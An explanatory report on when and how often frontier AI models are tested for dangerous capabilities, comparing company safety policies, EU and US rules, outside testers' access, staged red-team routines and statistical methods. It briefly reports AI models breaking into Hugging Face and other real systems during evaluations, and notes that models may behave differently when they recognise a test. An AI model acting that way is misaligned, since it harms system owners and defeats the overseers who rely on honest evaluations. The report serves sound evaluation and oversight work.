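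Even effective compute doesn't count improvements made after training, such as better scaffolds. The European Commission's code therefore lists the compute a model uses to answer, and its access to tools and users, as possible triggers for lighter tests.

The clearest trigger for testing is the release of a new model. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new leading model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After each completed round of post-training (the training that follows a model's main training run), it also checks the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

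This saves effort, but it works only if a quick check can spot the important changes. A model might improve considerably at virology while its general scores barely move. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also objects that test frequency should not depend on noticing jumps in ability, because by the time a company notices a jump, the jump may be too large for the safeguards the company has ready. The objection is strongest when noticing a jump is the only trigger for testing. If the company also tests at regular intervals, a jump is a good reason to bring the next test forward.

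An incident can also reveal an ability that tests missed. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses equipment that shows symptoms some time after it fails, so an inspection helps only if it comes before the symptoms. If a company monitors its users, suspicious requests may be an early symptom. With an open-weight model, the first visible symptom could be the harm itself, so incidents are a poor substitute for tests.

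The choice should also depend on whether a release can be reversed. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists reversibility among the factors that affect when to test, along with planned increases in model size and the kind of capability involved. A company that can withdraw a model may reasonably rely on regular tests after release. Open weights cannot be withdrawn, so for them the release is the most important trigger for testing.

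Each kind of trigger misses different changes, so the safest rule is to test as soon as any of them occurs. In the opening example, a developer would test when its 6.4-month limit ran out, even if it had released nothing new. If it finished a much larger model after two months, or connected the existing one to biological design software, it would test then.

Testing everything at every trigger would be too expensive, so the EU code allows lighter tests at these points, with a deeper assessment to follow if the results warrant one. But passing a light test should not delay the next full one. If a quick set of questions has a sensitivity of 0.25, three tests in a row have a 42% chance of missing an ability that is present, and a developer that postponed its red-team exercise after each pass could postpone it indefinitely.

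## The testing schedules that companies and laws set

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that used compute thresholds and time intervals to schedule its tests for dangerous capabilities, and other leading companies soon followed. Most of them have since replaced these numerical schedules with rules based on new releases, and lawmakers have added requirements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 company policies, and all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA include rules on when or how often to test.

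### The first numerical rules

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also promised to test them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic chose the fourfold interval to fit inside a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at the level of concern. A model that just missed the warning level at one test could have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which would leave a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) for training to continue while the evaluators worked. If a model triggered the warning before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It expected that more dangerous models might need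 testing after every doubling of effective compute.

OpenAI started with the stricter interval in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. It promised to evaluate all its leading models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. It also planned to test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to cover the worst known case. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set the longest compute interval of the three and aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

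At the rates of progress that Hillebrandt assumed in 2023, effective compute doubles about every five months, so a fourfold increase would take about 10 months and a sixfold increase about 13. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three-month limit would usually have come before the compute limit. The compute limits matter more within a large training run, where compute rises quickly. If a run increased effective compute a hundredfold after its first test, OpenAI's rule would require six more tests and Anthropic's three.

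Outsiders could check the three-month limit but not the multiples, because a company has to estimate its effective compute from its own data.

### Why Anthropic doubled its interval

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month limit to six months. It had completed its most recent evaluations three days late, and said the delay had improved them by giving its teams time to refine their elicitation. The shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as picking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' abilities.

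This argument is reasonable if the extra time makes the tests much more sensitive. By the formula for detection lag given earlier, a test run every six months has to detect an ability 80% of the time to match the average delay of a test run every three months that detects it 50% of the time. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its tests improved that much.

Anthropic also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of future progress. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and it concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

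The revised rule was still in force in version 2.2 of May 2025, which METR quotes. Anthropic would first assess a new or existing model quickly. It would then do a comprehensive assessment if automated tests in risky areas indicated at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated since the last comprehensive assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the executive responsible for the policy could still order it.

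### From numbers to events

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For some internal models that pose significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

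These are deadlines for publishing reports. A Risk Report has to include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy sets no interval for repeating the evaluations. A report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model were released just after that date, its first Risk Report could come about seven months later, unless Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable than earlier ones. The system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models fill part of this gap.

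OpenAI had already moved from numbers to events in version 2 of its framework, in April 2025. According to METR, the framework applies to every new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include:

- every leading model that OpenAI plans to release
- any system that can act on its own and substantially advances the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
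- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights
- a minor update that brings an unexpectedly large improvement.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 already had the release and improvement triggers described earlier, which apply until the company retires a model or releases a more capable one.

The table compares the main rules. A dash means that the rule has no trigger of that kind.

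| Policy | Measured increase | Time limit | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute | 3 months | – |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x effective compute | – | Every leading model |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | – |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4x effective compute | 6 months of accumulated improvements | An executive's decision |
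| Naver | 6x performance | 3 months | – |
| Microsoft | – | 6 months | During and after the main training run, and before release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | – | – | New model, major change in use or unexpected improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | – | – | First external release or material improvement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | – | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Significantly more capable model |

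Two of these rules are weaker than their schedules suggest. Naver, a South Korean internet company, designed its quarterly tests for the risk of losing control of an AI system, so they may not cover help with biological weapons. Microsoft's six-monthly test is a quick check for leading abilities, and only models that show them get a deeper assessment.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was again rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement followed the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the highest cyber threshold.

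The new rules will probably apply earlier in a model's development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to document its safety reasoning before it continues any leading reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed). By November, OpenAI had published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes a process in which the company evaluates models and safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next.

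### What the laws require

If a law requires a company to report on a model but not to run new tests, the company can meet the reporting deadline with old results.

The European Union comes closest to setting a legal testing schedule. Providers of the most advanced models can follow its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do not sign the code have to show compliance in another way. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

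A signatory to the code has to carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again if it has reason to believe that new facts have materially undermined its grounds for accepting the risk. Providers also normally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, and each update requires a new full assessment. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they define themselves.

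California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

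SB 53 sets no testing interval. It binds developers to the commitments in their own frameworks, such as a test every six months, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with. The framework a developer uses to comply with SB 53 may differ from its better-known policy. Anthropic, for example, says it addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Requiring developers to disclose whether outsiders took part is also weaker than requiring outsiders to audit the results.

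New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and reporting. It requires large developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours.

### For and against event triggers

The main argument for event triggers is that new abilities usually appear with new models. When a rule requires a test before every major release, evaluators find these abilities without waiting for a fixed date. They also avoid repeating expensive tests on a model that has hardly changed, and Anthropic's experience suggests they can use the time saved to improve their methods.

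OpenAI's testing of Astra is an example of an early check that worked. Internal tests before release found large improvements in the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, so it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

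The main objection to event-based testing is that the developer decides whether the event has happened. Google DeepMind has to judge whether an improvement is "material", Anthropic whether a model is "significantly more capable", and OpenAI whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Each company has a commercial reason to decide that a full test is unnecessary. Even an honest company can decide wrongly if its quick checks miss the change.

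A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can also miss a large change that builds up through small updates, as in the earlier example of open-weight releases. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this by comparing a model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. Other companies could adopt the same rule without returning to fixed multiples of compute.

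An event trigger can also miss progress made outside the company. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, but all of its example triggers involve a change to the model or its deployment. None of them clearly applies if users build a much better scaffold for an unchanged model.

Release may be the wrong event to schedule tests around. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could cause damage during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted him in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. His argument is strongest for models that can act on computer networks. For biological planning, where the main concern is human misuse, release still matters a great deal because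 it gives many more people access.

The EU code combines event triggers with a time limit, as did Anthropic's policy until February 2026. OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's would be easier to check if the companies set a maximum interval between tests and stated in advance which tests they will use to judge improvement and how large an improvement counts as material.

### How much time and access outside testers get

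A trigger determines when a test starts, but the result also depends on how long the evaluators have and what they can do with the model. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often share one usage-limited connection to the model, so they cannot run large tests before the release date.

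Published cases support their complaint. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Given how long the tests described earlier take, that is too short for most methods that could find a new planning ability. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days, so longer access is possible.

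Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- White-box access covers the whole model and allows evaluators to fine-tune it.

Giving evaluators more access to a model reduces the risk that they miss a dangerous ability. The EU code requires "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues propose basing the level of access on how much the model has changed. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues would consider white-box access when the release decision depends on the result.

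Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or details of a model's safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues believe companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and secure document rooms. These measures would take time to set up, so companies need to arrange them before a model is ready for testing.

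Outside testing before release also depends largely on the companies' goodwill, and an evaluator that insists on another two weeks may not get access to the next model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side". He attributes the short deadlines and limited access to this dependence.

The harder tests that replace saturated ones use more computing time and can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder cyber test based on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran it. Evaluators who cannot afford this have to use the easier tests.

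Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber abilities is easy to detect, but confirming one in biology would typically require slow and costly laboratory experiments. A six-month schedule is therefore realistic for written and computer-based biology tests, but much harder to meet with laboratory trials.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some work with models that could run code or use the internet and temporarily slowed its testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. On 31 August 2026, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

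The pauses were sensible, since an unsafe test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. But public models can become more useful to attackers while testing is paused, so a testing policy should state what happens when a test is overdue. The cautious choice would be to delay new models and treat existing ones as if they had crossed the threshold until testing resumes.

OpenAI has since given some outsiders much closer access. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, their staff can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super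 Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

This goes well beyond a few days of black-box access, but the four assessments mainly examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch them if they did not. None focuses on how much a model could help someone plan a biological attack.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

A permanent public laboratory could make biological testing less dependent on release dates. In autumn 2026, the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. The lab is meant to use AI for research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and aims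 to give the lab trusted access to its models. The lab is part of a wider £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so a modest share of the public money could pay for a series of similar trials. A permanent staff could reuse the harmless tasks, equipment and ethical approvals, so each new round would take less time to prepare. Whether this happens will depend on how the lab divides its budget between medical research and safety testing.

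The lab's independence also needs protection, because the companies whose models it may test could contribute twice as much as the government. The lab could reduce this conflict of interest by fixing its testing dates and methods in advance and publishing its conclusions without needing the companies' approval. It would also need guaranteed access to new models, even if their developers disliked its last result.

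## How repeated red-team exercises can detect a capability early

A single red-team exercise shows what teams achieved with particular models at one time. Repeating it can show whether models are becoming more useful for planning, possibly before any team produces a workable plan. But full exercises are too expensive to run for every new model, and a higher score in a later round may come from easier scenarios or more lenient judges.

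### A staged routine

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, a framework that Barrett and colleagues published in 2024, uses cheap tests to decide when an expensive one is worthwhile. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, credit it with a simple order: quick benchmarks come first, and an in-depth red-team exercise follows if the scores suggest high dual-use potential. A fuller version adds a middle stage and a fixed date:

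1. Evaluators run automatic questions and short agent tasks on every substantial new version of a model, including an old model with a new scaffold or tool.
2. If the version reaches a score that they set in advance, they give it long written tasks, and specialists check a sample of the plans that the automatic grader passed.
3. If enough of those plans are feasible, the evaluators run a full red-team exercise. They also run one when a set date arrives, whatever the earlier scores were.
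4. They turn the teams' findings into new automatic tests for the next version.

The fourth step follows a practice that *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes. OpenAI based automatic tests of GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 on requests that red-team testers had written. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 had revealed weaknesses, for example with misleading images, and the automatic tests made it easy to check for some of them again.

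The routine is based on the assumption that a model needs broad knowledge and the ability to do several shorter tasks before it can help much with a complete plan. If that is right, evaluators lose little by skipping the full exercise for a model that does badly on the short tests.

The trigger score needs a safety buffer below the dangerous level, like the pass marks described in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Evaluators can check the trigger against older models' scores. If the first model to write feasible plans scored 50% on the quick questions, a trigger of 50% would have given no warning, while a trigger of 40% might have sent its predecessor to the second stage. A model should set off the alert before it reaches the dangerous level. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports this order for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached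 the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but stayed below the critical level.

The main weakness of the routine is that a screening test can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose that the quick tests detect a dangerous planning ability 70% of the time, the long tasks 80% and the full exercise 90%. If their errors are independent, a model with the ability has about a 50% chance of being detected at all three stages (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). Even a very sensitive red-team exercise cannot help if the evaluators never start it, so the fixed date is essential.

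Quick tests are also most likely to miss the kind of help that red-team exercises are good at finding. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated tests are broad and easy to reproduce but poorly represent the back-and-forth of real misuse. A model with average scores may still be very useful if it catches a user's mistakes and asks good questions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

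Evaluators can measure how often the screening test misses a capable version by giving the long tasks to a random sample of versions that fell short of the trigger. If ten such versions all fail the long tasks too, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 26% of screened-out versions would have passed. Ten checks give only weak reassurance, but they would expose a very bad screening test. If one in three screened-out versions could pass the long tasks, ten checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one.

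### Making rounds comparable

Vaccaro and colleagues observe that red-team reports rarely include a baseline such as ordinary web search, and that many exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Such reports can't show a trend in how much models help people. Each round needs at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the same older model every round, and one with the new model.

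The invented scores below show why.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Older model | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| New model | – | 5.2 |

In round 2, teams using the new model scored 1.2 points higher than teams using the older model had in round 1. But teams using the older model and teams without a model each improved by 0.6 points between the rounds. The second round was probably easier, or its judges more generous, so the best estimate of the new model's advantage is the 0.6-point difference within round 2. If only the teams using the older model had improved, the likely explanation would have been that people had learned to use it better.

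The older model has to remain available for years. An open-weight model is the safest choice, because a company may withdraw or update a hosted one. The evaluators should also keep its settings and scaffold the same.

Search engines now add AI-written answers to their results, so a group with "only the internet" has more help than RAND's internet-only teams had in 2023, and the lead of a group that also uses a model can shrink. Evaluators can deal with this by running two internet groups. One uses ordinary search, which shows how much the model adds to what everyone already has. The other works with AI answers and chatbots blocked, as in Active Site's laboratory trial, to allow a closer comparison with earlier rounds. Even the second group's resources will change over time, because blocking cannot remove AI-written text from ordinary websites.

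A reasonable approach is to keep half of the scenarios private and unchanged in every round, and replace the others. The unchanged scenarios let evaluators check whether scores rose only because the new ones were easier. The new scenarios are needed because the old ones may leak or become outdated. If scores rise only on the old scenarios, evaluators should suspect a leak.

Each round should use new participants with similar backgrounds to those in earlier rounds. Mouton and colleagues found that some of RAND's teams pursued less ambitious goals than others because they disagreed about what was achievable, and that some participants had competing deadlines. They suggest giving all tems the same background information and more specific planning guidance, so that differences between plans better reflect the model's effect. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* also recommends that evaluators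 specify whom an evaluation is meant to represent, which would make it easier to recruit similar people again.

The judges should not know which group wrote a plan, or in which round. Evaluators can put all the plans into the same format and remove mentions of a model, though the writing style may still reveal who wrote some of them. They should also mix in plans from earlier rounds. If an old plan received 4.0 last year and receives 4.5 now, the judges have become more lenient, and rescoring several old plans lets the evaluators estimate by how much.

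Mouton and colleagues suggest that future judges could work separately and discuss only major disagreements, because RAND's judges mostly agreed from the start. This would save money, but the formal discussion lowered RAND's scores by more than half a point on average. If an institute dropped it between rounds, scores could rise for that reason alone. The institute should therefore score some plans both ways in the first round that uses the new method.

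### Partial progress and the best team

If evaluators record only whether a plan would work, they cannot see a model improve until it produces a workable plan. Giving partial credit lets them see improvement earlier, and scoring parts of a plan separately lets them see which parts are improving.

Models often help with some parts of a job and not others. Mouton and colleagues cite a study in which consultants using a language model produced work that was more than 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities, but were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer on tasks beyond them. An overall score can hide this difference. LLM A's lead on operations in RAND's exercise was not statistically significant, but it would have been a good reason to examine operational planning more closely in a second round.

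Evaluators should report the best team's score as well as the average, because one capable group is enough to cause harm. The best score depends partly on how many teams take part, since a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional team. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of four teams will score about 1.0 points above the average and the best of eight about 1.4 points. RAND had eight main teams with a model, whose best score was 5.11, and four without, whose best score was 4.32. About half of that gap could come from the number of teams alone. Evaluators should therefore compare equal numbers of teams, or report the share of teams above a fixed level.

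### When a jump comes from the scoring rule

Early signals are useful only if ability grows gradually, and researchers disagree about whether it always does. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. If biological planning emerged this way, one round of tests might find nothing and the next might find a dangerous ability.

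Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in measured ability usually come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. If researchers give credit only when all ten are right, the model earns it with probability p¹⁰.

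| Chance of getting each step right | Average partial credit | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily from one row to the next, but the last column stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 70% of steps right has a 56% chance of producing no fully correct answer in 20 attempts, so evaluators might conclude that it cannot do the task.

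Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on arithmetic and found that performance improved smoothly with model size when they measured how much of each answer was wrong. Even when they gave credit only for fully correct answers, using more questions showed that the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranked the correct option first.

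Other evidence suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already called it an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose a category. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and gave them 12 tests. On four tests, the models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Du and colleagues rescored two of those four tests with continuous measures, and the turning point remained.

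The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists more tasks on which scores still jump under a different scoring rule. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps in BIG-Bench. That statistic would not flag a jump across four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, though only in small models. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, says it is still contested whether these abilities appear suddenly.

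A third explanation is luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Among models of the same size, which differed only in their random starting point, some learned a skill and others did not, with few in between. The share that learned it grew gradually with size, so a series with one model of each size could show a sudden jump. The same split appeared, even with a continuous score, when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time. If this also happens in the largest models, a developer could train two versions in almost the same way and find that only one has a dangerous ability. This supports running the quick tests on every substantial version.

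The all-or-nothing score still matters in a red-team exercise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that in many practical settings, people care about an all-or-nothing outcome. A plan with nine correct steps and one fatal mistake does not work, so a jump in the number of workable plans is a real change for the user, even if the scoring rule explains why it looks sudden. Evaluators should therefore record both the all-or-nothing score and partial credit. If partial credit has been rising for several rounds, they should be prepared for a jump in workable plans.

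If both scores jump together, evaluators should check whether the test has changed. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump also appears with other measures, groups of questions and prompts. Evaluators can make these checks within days, using answers they have already collected and a few new runs.

Snell and colleagues also offer a way to predict an ability while models still score no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker models, and that the more training examples they used, the weaker the models in which it appeared. By extrapolating back to a model with almost no such examples, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Anthropic once used the same fourfold increase as its testing interval. The method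 has been tested on four ordinary language and mathematics tests, so nobody knows whether it works for long biological plans. Evaluators could try it first on harmless planning tasks.

### Forecasting rare answers

A red-team exercise can also miss an ability because the model shows it only rarely. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a red team that tries it 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Users who try it 100,000 times in total will almost certainly get at least one.

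Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from tests in which the dangerous answer never appears. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model gives a particular kind of answer, even if p is tiny. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. For the highest scores, the relationship with rarity is roughly a straight line:

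log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here one request in n scores above ψ. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to estimate how high the worst request is likely to score among many more requests.

One study used 100 to 1,000 test requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest probability that any single request, among 10,000 to 90,000, would get a model to provide it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed so badly that the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high. About a third were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

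The forecasting method from Jones and colleagues could help evaluators decide whether an exercise that produced no dangerous answers is evidence of low risk or was too small to find any. They also suggest using it to monitor a released model and estimate how much longer the risk will remain low. The method assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. It forecasts how often one model will give certain answers and doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do.

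### How many teams and how many false alarms

The figures in this part are separate calculations. The eight model-assisted plans in RAND's main exercise had a standard deviation of about one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many teams:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation, 1.96 reflects the significance level and 0.84 the 80% chance of detection. If both σ and d are one point, n is about 16. Detecting a half-point difference would require about 63 teams in each group. If better matching of teams reduced the standard deviation to 0.7 points, eight teams in each group would be enough to detect a one-point difference, so it is worth removing unnecessary differences between teams.

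A round with three groups of 16 would need 48 teams. With RAND's limit of 80 hours for each of a team's three members, they would work up to 11,520 hours, compared with 3,600 in 2023. Detecting a one-point change in a model's lead between rounds takes more teams, about 32 per group, because the result depends on four uncertain averages instead of two.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If each of ten independent rounds has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten independent sub-scores in a single round would cause the same problem. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used would guard against this, but evaluators would need about 27 teams per group instead of 16 and might take longer to detect a real improvement.

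Pooling several rounds reduces the number of teams needed in each. Four rounds with four teams per group provide about as much information as one round with 16 per group, if the effect stays the same across rounds. Evaluators should calculate the difference between groups within each round and then average the differences, so that an unusually easy round doesn't distort the result.

Pooling results across rounds works well for the older model, which doesn't change, but it can hide an improvement in new ones. If three models in a row give no help and the fourth adds a full point, the pooled average shows only a quarter of a point. Checking the pooled result after every round also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 19% over ten checks at the 5% level.

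**Sequential tests** allow for repeated checks from the start. After each round, the evaluators calculate how many times more likely the observed difference d would be if the model added one point than if it added nothing. With four teams per group and a standard deviation of one point, this ratio is:

e^(2d − 1)

This method multiplies the ratios from successive rounds and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the product falls below 1, the method resets it to 1, so that years of reassuring results do not delay a later warning. The table gives an invented example.

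| Round | Difference in points | Ratio for this round | Running product after any reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 37 |

No single round shows the difference of about 1.4 points needed for significance at the 5% level, but the third, fourth and fifth rounds together trigger the alarm. If models never helped, false alarms would be at least 20 rounds apart on average.

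Small rounds are slow to detect a modest improvement. A true one-point improvement would trigger the alarm after nearly four rounds on average, or almost two years if the institute ran two rounds a year. A two-point improvement would usually take one or two rounds. For modest improvements, the quick tests and long written tasks must therefore provide most of the early warning. After an alarm, the evaluators should repeat the comparison with new teams, and the developer should strengthen its safeguards while it waits for the result.

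### Cost, secrecy and new threats

The most obvious objection is that few institutes could pay for 48 teams every six months, especially when they also need enough time with each model before its release. The staged routine reduces the number of full exercises, and pooling lets each one be smaller. A single internet-only group can also serve as the baseline for several new models tested in the same round. Mouton and colleagues suggest saving participants' time by giving them starting information or an initial concept for the plan. That would make the exercise cheaper and the teams more alike, but it would no longer test whether a model can help with the part the organisers supplied.

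The exercise also creates harmful information, because every round produces attack plans that evaluators must keep if judges are to rescore them later. RAND worked on a protected network and left sensitive details out of its report, but an archive that grows every year is a bigger target for theft. Evaluators can reduce the danger by using harmless scenarios, such as the petunia task described earlier, to compare judges between rounds. They could then keep the harmless plans for rescoring and delete the dangerous ones after recording the scores and the reasons for them. They would still need some realistic scenarios, because a harmless task may not include the obstacles that matter to an attacker.

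Mouton and colleagues at RAND warn that too much standardisation can lead to "brittle solutions", which work against a fixed list of threats but fail against anything unexpected. They note that real attacks often differ from predicted ones, and they recommend adding scenarios and more varied participants over time. These changes conflict with the need to keep rounds the same.

Evaluators can divide each round into two parts, one to measure the trend and one to find new ways in which models help. In the fixed part, matched teams work on scenarios from earlier rounds, and only their scores count toward the trend. In the open part, a few teams choose their own approach and may combine several models or use new tools. RAND did something similar when it added a team of language model specialists partway through its exercise. If a team in the open part finds a new way in which models help, the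 evaluators can add a matching scenario to the fixed part of the next round.
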